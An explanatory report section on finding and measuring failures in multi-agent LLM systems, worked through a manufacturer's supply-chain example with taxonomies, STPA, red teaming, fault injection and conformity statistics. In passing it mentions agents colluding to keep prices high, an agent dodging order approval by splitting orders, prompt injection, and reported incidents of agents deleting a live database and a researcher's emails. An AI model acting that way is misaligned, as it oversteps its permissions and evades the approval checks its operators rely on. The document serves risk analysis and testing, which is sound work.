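The trace of a failed run may also look normal. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, reports that most failures were silent errors of meaning. The run finished without an error message, and only a person reading the output could see that it was wrong. The kinds of error also differed between underlying models, so replacing the model may make an old list of errors out of date. In the supply chain, every message after the misreading is consistent with the others. If the trace doesn't include the original bar chart, a careful reader could read all of it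 and find nothing wrong.

Failures are harder to recognise from the final answer alone. *MAESTRO* gave LLM judges the system's last response and the correct answer, and the judges had trouble recognising failures such as timeouts. In one example, agents reviewing each other's work got stuck in an endless loop. The correct answer appeared repeatedly in their messages, but the system never delivered it.

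*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a newer taxonomy built from traces. It allows several labels for one failure because several causes may interact. It covers only communication failures and leaves those involving planning, chains of tools, persistent memory and shared files to later work. It also can't capture every problem in runs that reached the correct result, which is a serious gap for risk management. If the manufacturer's procurement agent orders for 105,000 units and the supplier happens to be out of stock, no harm follows, and a study of failed runs would leave out one of the firm's most useful traces.

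One response is to build a separate list for each system. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) treats MAST as the reference catalogue and a strong baseline, but argues that no general list can cover a particular system's tools, roles and subject matter. Its method, AdaMAST, keeps a few broad dimensions fixed and generates the failure modes from the system's own traces. No person writes the definitions or labels the traces. The method accepts a taxonomy only if independent automated annotators apply it consistently to traces that the method has not used before. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people would be, because they may share the blind spots of the models that produced the traces.

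A local list should be useful if failures within a fixed system tend to be few in kind and to recur, as *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues. The manufacturer could then learn a good deal from its first few dozen bad forecasts. But the argument depends on the system staying fixed, and firms often replace models and add agents.

### Reasoning from the agents' goals

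Traces can only show failures that have already happened. Theorists try to work out from the agents' situation what failures could happen, including in systems nobody has built. The most extensive attempt is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation.

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete, and by whether the agents' objectives are the same, partly different or completely opposed. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same objective fail to cooperate. *Conflict* occurs when agents with partly different objectives end up with one outcome although another would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. *Collusion* occurs when agents cooperate although people wanted them to compete, as sellers in a market should. They leave out cooperation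 between agents with completely opposed objectives, because in that case one agent can gain only what another loses.

The manufacturer can apply this to plans as well as to existing agents. Suppose its suppliers start bidding through their own agents. The firm wants those agents to compete, so it should ask how they might together keep prices high. It could not find this risk in traces of its present system, because no supplier has an agent yet.

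The theory also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on traces from current systems. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to diminish as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they arise when agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want, and more capable agents pursue their objectives more effectively. If they are right, a list based on today's failures will mostly cover problems that better models would reduce.

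One of their experiments shows how theory can help researchers find a failure that tests of single agents would miss. Driving on the left or the right is safe as long as everyone does the same. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on the American practice of moving right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian practice of moving left. A separate vision model described each traffic scene to them. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without this training.

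Each driver was following its own rules correctly. The experiment used old models and a deliberate mismatch, so it can't show how often agents with incompatible conventions meet. But greater intelligence wouldn't obviously help two drivers with opposite habits and no time to talk. Companies could create the same problem without noticing. For example, a purchasing agent might treat a delivery date as the day goods leave the factory, while the logistics agent it's connected to treats it as the day they arrive.

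Besides the three failure modes, Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that a group has but its members lack), and security threats specific to groups. They say that the list may be incomplete and that its entries can overlap. They place the correlated failures of similar agents under network effects, so they treated monoculture as a cause several months before the first Gradient Institute report called it a failure. They also place the spread of errors under network effects, whereas Reid and colleagues count a cascade as a failure in both reports, so researchers who agree on the distinction between causes and failures can still classify a particular item differently.

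Reasoning from objectives works badly when agents fail through incompetence. The four supply-chain agents have compatible objectives, and none of them is behaving strategically. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge failures of this type and discuss them among the risk factors, but neither of their two questions would lead an analyst to the misread chart. The approach also needs a statement of each agent's objective. An LLM agent's written instruction is only a guide to that objective, because the agent may behave as though it had a somewhat different goal.

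### Examining one handoff

Engineers have long had to find failures in aircraft and chemical plants before those failures kill anyone. Two of their methods suit handoffs between agents, such as when the forecasting agent tells the procurement agent how many units to plan for.

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team takes one component at a time and writes down its function, the ways that function could fail, the causes, the effects on the next component and on the whole system, and how anyone would notice. The function here is to supply a correct quantity for each product. The quantity could be too high, too low, missing, late or attached to the wrong product. If it is too high, the procurement agent buys too much, and the firm ends up with surplus materials and a disrupted factory schedule. The cause could be a misread chart, an old sales report or a promotion counted twice.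 Under "how anyone would notice", the team would have to write that nobody would until managers saw the unusual activity, which is itself a useful finding.

Teams often go on to score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the scores. With invented scores, the inflated forecast gets 243 (9 × 3 × 9) and a late forecast gets 40 (4 × 5 × 2). These results help the team decide what to examine first, but 243 does not mean six times the risk of 40, because an 8 on such a scale isn't twice as bad as a 4. The result can also look like a measurement when the scores are guesses. Scoring frequency and severity is also part of risk analysis.

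FMEA was designed for parts that can fail in a manageable number of ways, such as a valve that can stick open, stick shut or leak. A language model can produce almost any sentence, so the team has to write broad entries such as "forecast too high" and may miss important causes. A more basic limitation is that FMEA starts with a component that fails. In the game-console case, the inventory and pricing agents both did what their designers intended, so a team could approve each row of the worksheet without noticing that the two actions were incompatible.

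*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which comes from Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, addresses that limitation. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems trained by trial and error, explains that STPA treats accidents as the result of inadequate control and does not assume a chain of broken components. The STPA handbook divides the method into four steps, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025).

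The team first defines the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states of the system, that could lead to them. For the manufacturer, a loss is money spent on materials it can't use, and the hazard is that the firm has committed itself to buying far more than it can sell. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, shows that a team can then get a safety constraint by inverting the hazard. Here, the constraint is that the firm must not commit itself to buying far more than it can sell. This is nearly the first item in the treatment plan, but the team still has to work out how to enforce it and whether doing so is worthwhile.

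Next the team draws the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what information comes back. The forecast directs procurement, and the purchase orders direct the suppliers. Suppliers send confirmations to the procurement agent, which passes the information to production. Nothing returns to the forecasting agent, not even the fact that its last figure led to an order ten times the usual size. The team finds this missing feedback loop before it has considered any errors.

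The third step is to ask how each control action could be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six possibilities. Applying it to the forecast gives these results:

| The forecast is... | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Absent | The procurement agent reuses last quarter's figure |
| Incorrect | It buys materials for 105,000 units instead of 10,500 |
| Mistimed | It misses the supplier's normal deadline and pays for a rush order |
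| Out of sequence | A correction arrives before the forecast it corrects, and the wrong figure replaces the right one |
| Prolonged | It keeps buying for a seasonal product after the season has ended |
| Stopped early | The message breaks off, so some product lines get no materials |

The final step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. For the incorrect forecast, the chart may use an abbreviation that the agent handles badly, or the image may be blurred. The team should also ask why nothing stopped the error. The procurement agent may have no access to past sales, and the production agent may have taken the supplier's confirmation as evidence that the forecast was right. Neither of these last two explanations involves a malfunction. Some versions of STPA, including the one in *RL-STPA*, add a fifth step in which the team turns its findings into safety requirements, so they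 begin to treat risks as well as identify them.

This thoroughness takes time. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* gives the example of a system with 5 components and 20 control actions, which can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, or 16 scenarios per control action. If every agent in a group can direct every other, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1) directed links. With one control action per link, at the same ratio, four agents would give 192 scenarios to examine and ten agents would give 1,440. Most groups have fewer links than that, but a swarm may come close.

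Engineers already use language models to look for hazards. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that LLMs were effective at exploring problems systematically with the checklist. But a tool that does this is itself an LLM system and can have hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool, treating the model, its output validator, a voting mechanism, the report release gate and the on-call engineer as controllers. The analysis found an unlogged model call, a report emailed with unresolved validation errors, and a doctored system description that influenced the results.

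These hazards lie mostly in the software and procedures around the model. Hazard analysis can find some that coding traces can't, such as the unlogged call, which leaves no trace to code. STPA considers worst cases and does not estimate how likely any of these events is.

The main weakness of STPA with LLM agents is its reliance on a diagram of the system. In a conventional machine, each box and arrow corresponds to something an engineer built. *RL-STPA* has to reinterpret the steps because trained behaviour doesn't divide up so neatly, and LLM agents presumably fit the method even less well, since they can use their tools in ways the diagram doesn't show. A team that draws an arrow labelled "submit order for approval" may not think of an agent that avoids approval by splitting the order. And if two agents both edit a calendar that the team forgot to include, the analysis will miss every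 scenario involving the calendar, even if it otherwise looks complete.

### Making the system fail on purpose

A red team can find the agent that splits orders, because it runs the real agents and can watch what they do under pressure. Red teaming can therefore discover new failure modes as well as test whether a known one still occurs. Reid and colleagues recommend adversarial tests especially for rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 forecasts, a hundred ordinary test runs will miss it about nine times in ten, but a tester who suspects that abbreviated figures cause failures can put one in every chart.

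With several agents, testers can also interfere with the connections between them. Reid and colleagues suggest feeding in corrupted outputs, delayed responses and contradictory results from tools, or making an agent unavailable, then observing whether the group contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. They propose this as a check before deployment, but it can also reveal failures nobody had listed. The manufacturer could replace the forecasting agent with one that is always wrong by a factor of ten and see which of the other three agents challenges the forecast. It could then delay the supplier's confirmation to see whether the production agent waits for it or reorganises the factory based on the forecast alone.

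A red team is limited by its members' imagination and by time. People who know about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, will probably look for it. They may not consider that two honest agents could understand "stable" differently. Slow failures are even harder to find. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the hunt for the contact list, and an afternoon's test might have ended while the mistake still looked harmless.

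Testers can also produce a failure that would hardly ever occur outside the test. The firm still shouldn't ignore it, since an attacker or an unlucky customer might create the same conditions. But a successful attack in a test shows only that the failure is possible, so the firm still has to find out how likely those conditions are.

### Learning from incidents

Records of real failures show what goes wrong outside the artificial conditions of a test. Aviation and medicine have learned a great deal from such records, but very few exist for groups of AI agents.

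Three public collections record harms from AI that have become public: the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Reid and colleagues point out that this favours dramatic events, such as a coding agent on the Replit platform deleting a company's live database, or an OpenClaw agent deleting the emails of a safety researcher at Meta. Nobody collects the quieter failures that companies find and fix internally. Both of these well-known cases involved a single agent, so someone studying the best-known incidents would learn almost nothing about how agents fail *together*.

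Research data have a similar gap. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* describes labelled records of multi-agent failures as "extremely scarce", especially those that identify the root cause. The MAST dataset has helped, but its traces come from popular research frameworks, not companies' purchasing departments.

Even a full incident report may mislead. Investigators look for the step that caused the harm, but Reid and colleagues note that sometimes no single step caused it, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. An investigator filling in a form with a box for "agent at fault" would be inclined to blame the pricing agent for the unsold game consoles. The next reader would conclude that pricing agents are unreliable and miss that nobody had connected pricing to inventory.

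The manufacturer can't fix the shortage of public data, but it can keep its own records. These should cover near misses, such as the oversized order that a supplier happened to refuse, and should include the original inputs as well as the agents' messages. If failures in one system do recur, these records will soon be more useful to the firm than any public database, although they won't include failures that haven't happened yet.

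### Why no list is known to be complete

The firm's list of failures may be incomplete even if it uses all of these methods and, after a while, stops finding anything new. Any number of traces and tests is still a finite sample of what the agents might do, and a failure that needs an unusual customer, a busy week and a particular phrase may not have occurred in it.

A list can cover every case if its categories are broad enough. For example, every forecast is too high, too low or about right. But the category "too high" gives an engineer little help in deciding what to test. Once the entries are specific enough to be useful, they are no longer guaranteed to cover everything. The STPA checklist is limited in a similar way, because it may cover every way a given arrow in the diagram can go wrong, but it doesn't cover arrows that the diagram leaves out.

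A list of failures that was complete when written can become incomplete as the system and the firm's objectives change. Reid and colleagues advise testing an agent again after any update to its software, because a new model version can change how the whole group behaves. New objectives may also change what counts as a failure.

People can sometimes estimate how much a list leaves out. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate the number of bugs in a program, and the manufacturer could use it for failure modes. If two teams search separately, and one finds 12 failure modes, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists (these numbers are invented), the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the teams have found 16,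 so about four remain to be found.

The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. Both assumptions are probably wrong. Failures that are hard for one team to find are usually hard for the other, so the real total is probably higher than 20. The problem gets worse if both teams ask the same language model for ideas. Their lists might then share 9 entries instead of 6, and the estimate would fall to about 13, the number of failures they had found between them. Because both teams had missed the same failures, the firm would conclude that its list was complete.

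## Measuring how likely a failure is

The manufacturer's list of failure modes doesn't show how often each one happens. The manufacturer's directors need a rate, such as the number of bad orders per 1,000 forecasts. The agents are new, so there is almost no operating history from which to calculate one. The engineers have to make the failures happen where they will do little harm, usually in a simulation.

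### Building the simulation

In a simulation of a multi-agent system, real agents act in an artificial environment. An agent's next step depends on the messages it has received and on what it has already done, so it may behave differently in the tenth exchange from the first. Sending each agent a list of separate prompts would take fewer resources, but it would leave out this history. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend simulating the whole system: the environment, the agents, their infrastructure and the controls on them.

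The environment is everything the agents observe and act on. For the manufacturer, it includes sales reports, suppliers and a factory with limited capacity. Engineers can write rules for it (a supplier confirms within a day unless it is out of stock), fit a predictive model to past records, or have another language model act as a "storyteller" that invents the replies. Rules make runs easier to repeat exactly, while a storyteller produces more varied replies, including some that no real supplier would send. The sales reports should be old ones whose figures a person has checked, because otherwise nobody can tell when the forecasting agent has misread one.

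The agents in a test need the same models, instructions, tools and memory as in deployment. Reid and colleagues warn that anyone who rewords a prompt or adds a tool is effectively testing a different agent. For example, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models a wrong answer that seven other participants had all given, and the models adopted it 13.3% of the time. The rate fell to 4.2% when the researchers added a single sentence with arbitrary group names, which put the model in "Group Blue" and labelled the other participants "Group Green".

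The simulation also has to include the channels and files the agents share and every control on the agents. If a buyer has to approve large orders, a person or program has to stand in for her. A program that rejects every wrong order would make the system look much safer than it is.

Before the first run, the engineers should also write down what counts as a failure, such as an order for more than twice the materials the factory needs. They then start the agents, log every message and action, and compare the outcome with the correct one.

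### What to vary

Once the simulation works, engineers can vary one condition at a time and see whether the failure rate changes. They might reword an instruction without changing its meaning, disconnect a tool, delay messages or alter the environment halfway through a task. If rewording alone doubles the failure rate, the original rate applied only to one prompt, and the firm shouldn't rely on it for long.

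The number of agents is also worth varying, because a group can pass a tipping point. *From Spark to Fire*, a 2026 paper on error cascades, models an error as an infection. Let **s**(*t*) list how likely each agent is to hold the error at step *t*. While few agents hold it,

**s**(*t* + 1) ≈ ((1 − δ)*I* + β*A*) **s**(*t*)

Here β is the rate at which the error passes along a link, δ is the rate at which agents recover from it, *A* is a matrix showing which agents can influence which others, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves the list unchanged. The error spreads at first if βρ(*A*) > δ. The term ρ(*A*) is the largest eigenvalue of *A* in absolute size, and it measures how strongly an error can circulate through the links.

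If every agent can message every other, ρ(*A*) is one less than the number of agents. Suppose β is 0.1 and δ is 0.6, both invented values. With four agents, βρ(*A*) is 0.3, which is below δ, so the error dies out. With ten agents it is 0.9, which is above δ, so the error spreads even though each agent is as reliable as before. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ(*A*) is zero. An error can't circulate there, but it can still travel down the chain and cause a bad order on the way, so this threshold would be of little use for the manufacturer's forecasts. The model's fitted curves stayed close to the observed spread in several arrangements, which is encouraging, but fitting known results is easier than predicting new ones.

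### Why one run is not enough

Because of random sampling, the same starting conditions can lead to different outcomes. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six recent models to fill the blank in each of ten sentences, and repeated every request 100 times. In 26 of the 60 combinations of model and sentence, at least two different words each appeared in five or more trials. Someone who asked only once would have seen one word and might have taken it for the model's only answer.

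An agent that makes no errors in a test can still make them in use. Suppose the forecasting agent reads 300 charts without an error. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The test therefore gives reasonable grounds to rule out error rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. At 1,000 forecasts a year, a rate of 1% would mean about ten misreadings.

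After *n* runs with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. The firm would therefore need about 3,000 runs without a failure to rule out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence.

The engineers also have to decide what to repeat. Reading 20 charts 100 times each gives 2,000 results, which would show very precisely how the agent handles those 20 charts but could miss a layout that confuses it. Reading 2,000 different charts gives a much better estimate of the overall error rate. Repeated readings of one chart are useful for finding out whether the agent always misreads it or only sometimes. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's results are also precise but limited, since they cover only ten sentences.

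### Injecting faults

Suppose the engineers take the second approach, and the forecasting agent misreads 4 of 2,000 different charts. (All the test counts for the manufacturer are invented.) Its estimated error rate is 0.2%. But four is a small number, and another 2,000 charts could easily produce two errors or seven. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.51%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments.

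The firm also needs to know how often the other agents act on a misread figure. Four cases are too few to tell, so the engineers generate more with *fault injection*, the red team's technique of feeding in wrong figures. In 50 runs, they replace a correct forecast with a wrong one, such as 105,000 for 10,500. The procurement, production and logistics agents all act on the wrong figure in 45 runs, and one of them queries it in time in the other 5. The error therefore gets through in 90% of runs, with a 95% interval from 78% to 97%.

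The expected number of events in a year is then

1,000 forecasts × 0.002 misreadings per forecast × 0.9 that get through = 1.8

An "event" here is a misread forecast that all three downstream agents act on. The figure is an average. If the errors occur independently, the firm has about an 83% chance of at least one event in a given year. A first year without an event would therefore be weak evidence that the problem had gone away.

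The uncertainty in the misreading rate alone gives a range of about 0.5 to 4.6 events a year. The uncertainty in the 90% figure matters much less, so if the engineers have time for more tests, they should test more charts. If they found 16 misreadings in 8,000 charts, the estimated rate would still be 0.2%, but the range would narrow to roughly 1.0 to 2.9 events a year.

The firm would need around 2,200 full simulation runs, each with all four agents, to see four natural events. Fault injection lets it split the problem, so it needs only 50 full runs and 2,000 readings by a single agent.

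The saving depends on the injected errors being like the real ones. Suppose the forecasting agent sometimes misreads 10.5K as 15K. An error that small probably gets past the other agents more often than a tenfold one, so tests that inject only tenfold errors would underestimate how often errors get through. The chart matters too if the procurement agent can open the sales report and check it. When testers inject a wrong figure alongside a clear chart, the procurement agent reads the chart correctly and objects. But when the error is real, the forecasting agent has misread the chart, and the procurement agent may well misread it too if both use the same model. The engineers should therefore include the four charts that caused real errors in their injection tests.

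They should also record where each error stopped. If the production agent questions the forecast after procurement has placed the order, the firm avoids the overtime but is still left with the materials it ordered. The test's validity, including whether 1.8 events in simulation means 1.8 in the factory, is a separate question.

### Choosing a baseline

A rate of 1.8 events a year is hard to interpret on its own. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing a group of agents with a single agent, a human team, the group's own past performance and, where it can be calculated, the best possible result.

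The single-agent comparison shows whether dividing the work among several agents helps. Both sides need equal computing power, because a group that uses five times as much might do better for that reason alone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gave the single agent extra rounds of reasoning to match the group's total budget.

The result of comparing a chain of agents with a single agent also depends on which single agent is used. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested chains in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor works out the problem using that proposal, and a critic reviews the result. He concluded that chains without structured handoffs perform worse than a competent single model. On the exam questions in his study, three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o in such a chain got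 57.4% right, compared with 92.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and 43.7% for GPT-4o alone. The comparison with Gemini is more relevant to a firm that can buy any model, and the comparison with GPT-4o alone to a firm that has to use GPT-4o.

Human baselines are useful because people make these mistakes too. If the firm's planning staff used to let through three comparable errors a year, 1.8 would be an improvement. Ideally, people and agents would do the same tasks. Soffer and colleagues compare their models' 13.3% with an earlier study in which people went along with an obviously wrong answer 32% of the time. This suggests the models were less easily swayed, but the tasks differed too much to be sure.

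Comparing results with past performance can reveal a decline if the test is large enough. If the forecasting agent misread 4 charts in 2,000 last year and misreads 8 in 2,000 this year, its error rate may have doubled. But the interval for the new rate is 0.17% to 0.79%, which overlaps heavily with the old one. Running both versions on the same charts, as was done after the units patch, would give a clearer comparison.

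### A measure for each failure mode

The misread forecast is a cascade, and the firm's other failure modes need different measures. The table below gives a measure for each of the six failure modes that Reid and colleagues listed in 2025.

| Failure mode | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | Error amplification | The group's failure rate divided by the failure rate of one agent doing the same job |
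| Inter-agent communication failure | Missed clarifications | Ambiguous messages that the receiver acts on without asking, divided by all ambiguous messages |
| Monoculture collapse | Similarity of answers | Average similarity between the answers that agents give separately to the same questions |
| Conformity bias | Dropped correct answers | Questions an agent gets right alone but wrong after seeing its peers' answers, divided by those it gets right alone |
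| Deficient theory of mind | Accuracy in predicting peers | Correct predictions of another agent's next action, divided by all predictions |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Distance from the best joint outcome | The shortfall from the best total result, divided by that result |

Some of these measure a cause of failure, so they don't directly give its likelihood. For example, similar answers and dropped answers both make false consensus more likely. To find out how often false consensus happens, the firm has to run the whole panel of agents and count how often they agree on a wrong answer.

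### Error amplification

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of group across six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software repair. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. In *independent* groups, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. *Centralised* groups had an orchestrator, agents in *decentralised* groups debated with one another, and *hybrid* groups combined an orchestrator with debate.

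The best-known result is that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. The figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra work arises when coordination breaks down, based on the text that the agents produced while working. It does not mean that independent groups fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible here. The single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a group that failed every time would fail only 1.87 times as often.

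Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply slightly lower ratios of 1.18 for independent groups and 0.98 to 1.03 for the other three. On average, adding agents barely changed how often the work failed, except in independent groups, where no agent compared the answers.

Those averages combine tasks with very different results. On financial analysis, where agents could examine filings and news in parallel, centralised groups failed 0.57 times as often as a single agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, independent groups failed 1.92 times as often. The manufacturer's chain looks more like the second task, but measuring its own failure ratio would be better than borrowing one.

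*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, a 2026 preprint, gives an upper limit for simple cases. If *n* agents each handle a separate part of a job, their errors are independent, and any one error spoils the result, the group fails at most *n* times as often as one agent. Four agents that each err 0.2% of the time would fail as a group just under 0.8% of the time (1 − 0.998⁴). A claim that four such agents fail 17 times as often as one must therefore be based on a different measure or different assumptions.

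Failure rates also depend on the type of error. Kim and colleagues tracked "numerical drift", which includes mistakes in rounding and converting units. It affected 20.9% to 24.1% of the single agents' work, compared with 18.3% in centralised and decentralised groups and 26.4% in hybrid groups. A firm that mainly worries about quantities should look at the rate of numerical drift before the overall ratio.

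### Tracing where an error began

Error amplification shows how much worse a group does, but not which agent is responsible. Barrak's method helps identify the agent by comparing the answer at every stage with the correct one. An agent *repairs* an error if it receives a wrong answer and passes on a right one, and it does *harm* if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. If the final answer is wrong, the error's origin is the stage where the answer last became wrong, or the planner if it was wrong throughout.

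He ran eight combinations of three models on 673 multiple-choice questions about code, logic and school exams. In one combination, Gemini 2.5 Pro planned, Claude Sonnet 4 executed and GPT-4o reviewed. Without structured handoffs, this chain got 71.7% of the coding questions right, while Gemini alone got 99.2%. All three chains that ended with GPT-4o scored between 71% and 74% on these questions, and all three that ended with Gemini scored 99.2%. The last agent apparently answered each question afresh and ignored or overruled the earlier agents' work.

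With structured handoffs, all eight chains scored between 89% and 99.2% on these questions. Barrak credits the handoffs, but something else seems to have changed too. Claude got 46.5% of the coding questions wrong when it worked alone and only 3.9% wrong as the planner in a structured chain. The planner comes first, so no handoff could have helped it. The new prompts or answer format may explain much of the gain. If the manufacturer adopts a structured handoff, it should check the forecasting agent's own error rate before and after, so that it doesn't credit the handoff with an improvement that came from a better prompt.

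The repair rates also need care, because they appear to be percentages of all answers handled, not only of the wrong ones. Barrak reports that Claude, as executor, repaired 10.0% and harmed 0.25%, which correspond exactly to 79 and 2 of the 789 exam answers it handled. If each planner made its errors evenly across its chains, about 160 of those answers were wrong when they reached Claude, and it fixed roughly half of them.

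The manufacturer could make the same mistake. Its downstream agents stopped 5 of 50 injected errors, or 10%. Those 5 would be 0.02% of all forecasts. The calculation of 1.8 events should use the 10%, not the 0.02%.

### Dropping correct answers under peer pressure

Tests of conformity in language models follow Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, gave 11 models 3,299 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then again after six other agents had given a scripted wrong answer. The conformity rate is the share of answers that were right the first time and wrong the second:

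conformity rate = (right alone and wrong with peers) / (right alone)

GPT-4o dropped 24.4% of its correct answers. The share rose to 37.9% when the other agents answered correctly for several rounds before giving a wrong answer.

Weng and colleagues also reversed this history, so that the other agents were wrong in the early rounds and right in the last one. Five leading models of the time then got wrong, on average, 47.2% of the questions they had originally answered correctly, even though the other agents now gave the right answer. A test with only one round would miss these effects, which is a practical reason for simulating longer histories.

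The conformity rate counts any wrong answer, whether or not it matches the group's. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used only the factual questions that a model had answered correctly alone, and counted switches to the group's answer separately from switches to other wrong answers. Some of the latter probably reflect confusion more than conformity.

Random sampling also inflates the rate. A model that gets a question right nine times in ten may answer it correctly alone and then wrongly alongside its peers, even if they had no influence on it. Testers can allow for this by asking the model each question twice alone, then subtracting from the rate the share of correct first answers that it gets wrong the second time.

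Rajasekaran and Vasileiou compared whole distributions of answers. They asked the model each question 100 times alone and 100 times with each size of peer group, using the same set of random orders for the options. When the group backed a word that the model itself often used, the model's use of it rose by an average of 22 percentage points with one peer and 49 points with ten. When the group backed a word that gave the sentence a very different meaning, the average shift was zero. The sentences had no single correct answer, so these figures measure influence rather than error, but they suggest that plausible mistakes are the ones that spread. Conformity also persists in newer models. With ten peers and a plausible word, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

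Conformity depends strongly on difficulty. Zhu and colleagues tested a small Llama model on 57 subjects and found a correlation of −0.777 between its accuracy in a subject and its conformity there. A firm that tests only easy charts will therefore underestimate conformity. The manufacturer should report results for easy and hard charts separately, then weight them by how often each kind arrives.

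The test also has to match how the agents will work. In Soffer and colleagues' experiments, asking the models to reason before answering cut the average rate from 13.3% to 6.7%. Without that reasoning, labels that placed the peers in the model's own group raised it to 16.7%, and one correct peer from the other group raised it further, to 21.4%. One dissenter sharply reduced conformity in Asch's experiments with people, but it would be risky to assume that adding a sceptical agent from another vendor has the same effect.

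### Missed clarifications

To measure missed clarifications, testers write messages that a careful receiver would not act on without asking for clarification. A message might give a quantity without a unit, or call a substation "stable" without saying whether repairs have finished. In an invented example, a receiver that acts on 30 of 40 such messages without asking misses 75% of the clarifications it needed.

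The testers should include some clear messages, because an agent that asks about everything would never miss a needed clarification but would bring the supply chain to a halt. They should also vary the length of the messages and how much earlier conversation the receiver can see, because an agent may have received the missing detail and lost it.

Some communication failures can't be found in the logs. Two agents may each be sure they understood the other when they didn't, or one may never have sent a message the other needed. Reid and colleagues suggest asking the agents during a task to describe its current state and comparing their answers. If the procurement agent says an order is provisional and the production agent says it is final, they have misunderstood each other even if every message looked clear. But an agent's account of what it knows may not match what drives its actions, so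 the answers can suggest a misunderstanding but can't prove one.

### Similarity of answers

For multiple-choice answers, similarity can simply be the share of questions on which two agents agree. For longer answers, testers turn each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

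The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. Kim and colleagues' groups averaged between 0.41 and 0.50, although elsewhere in the paper they describe the same figures as the share of subtasks that several agents repeated.

Cosine similarity is better for comparing opinions than quantities. "Order materials for 10,500 units" and "order materials for 105,000 units" are almost the same sentence, so they would probably score near 1. Agents can also give similar answers because they are all correct, which is no cause for concern.

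Counting shared errors is more useful for the manufacturer. Suppose two agents each misread 0.2% of charts. Both would misread the same chart once in 250,000 if their errors were independent, but once in 500 if they always misread the same charts. The engineers can give the second agent the charts that the first misread. If it misreads most of them too, its agreement adds very little evidence that a reading is correct.

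### Predicting other agents

Reid and colleagues suggest having agents place "bets" on what other agents will do next. A monitor outside the group compares each prediction with what happens. In the game-console case, the inventory agent might predict that the pricing agent would leave prices unchanged, and the 250% increase would make that prediction wrong.

High accuracy can be misleading when one action is very common. If the production agent accepts 95% of the forecasts it receives, a procurement agent that always predicts "accept" will be right 95% of the time, even with no information about the production agent. Testers should compare the agents' accuracy with that of always predicting the most common action, or measure it only on the 5% of cases where the production agent objected.

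Asking an agent for a prediction may also change the result, because the question prompts it to think about the other agents. One way to avoid this is to pause the run, ask a copy of the agent instead, and let the original continue without seeing the question.

### Distance from the best joint outcome

When agents have conflicting goals, testers need a measure of the total result. Suppose the inventory and cash agents have to get a company through a quarter, and the best combined plan would earn $500,000. If the agents' actual purchases earn $425,000, they fall short by 15%. (These figures are invented too.)

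In a simulation, the engineers know the demand in advance, so they may be able to calculate the best plan exactly. Reid and colleagues note that this is generally possible only in testing. If the problem is too complex for an exact calculation, engineers can compare the agents' plan with one produced by a single agent that has both goals and all the information. The single agent's plan may not be the best possible, so the true shortfall could be larger than the measured one.

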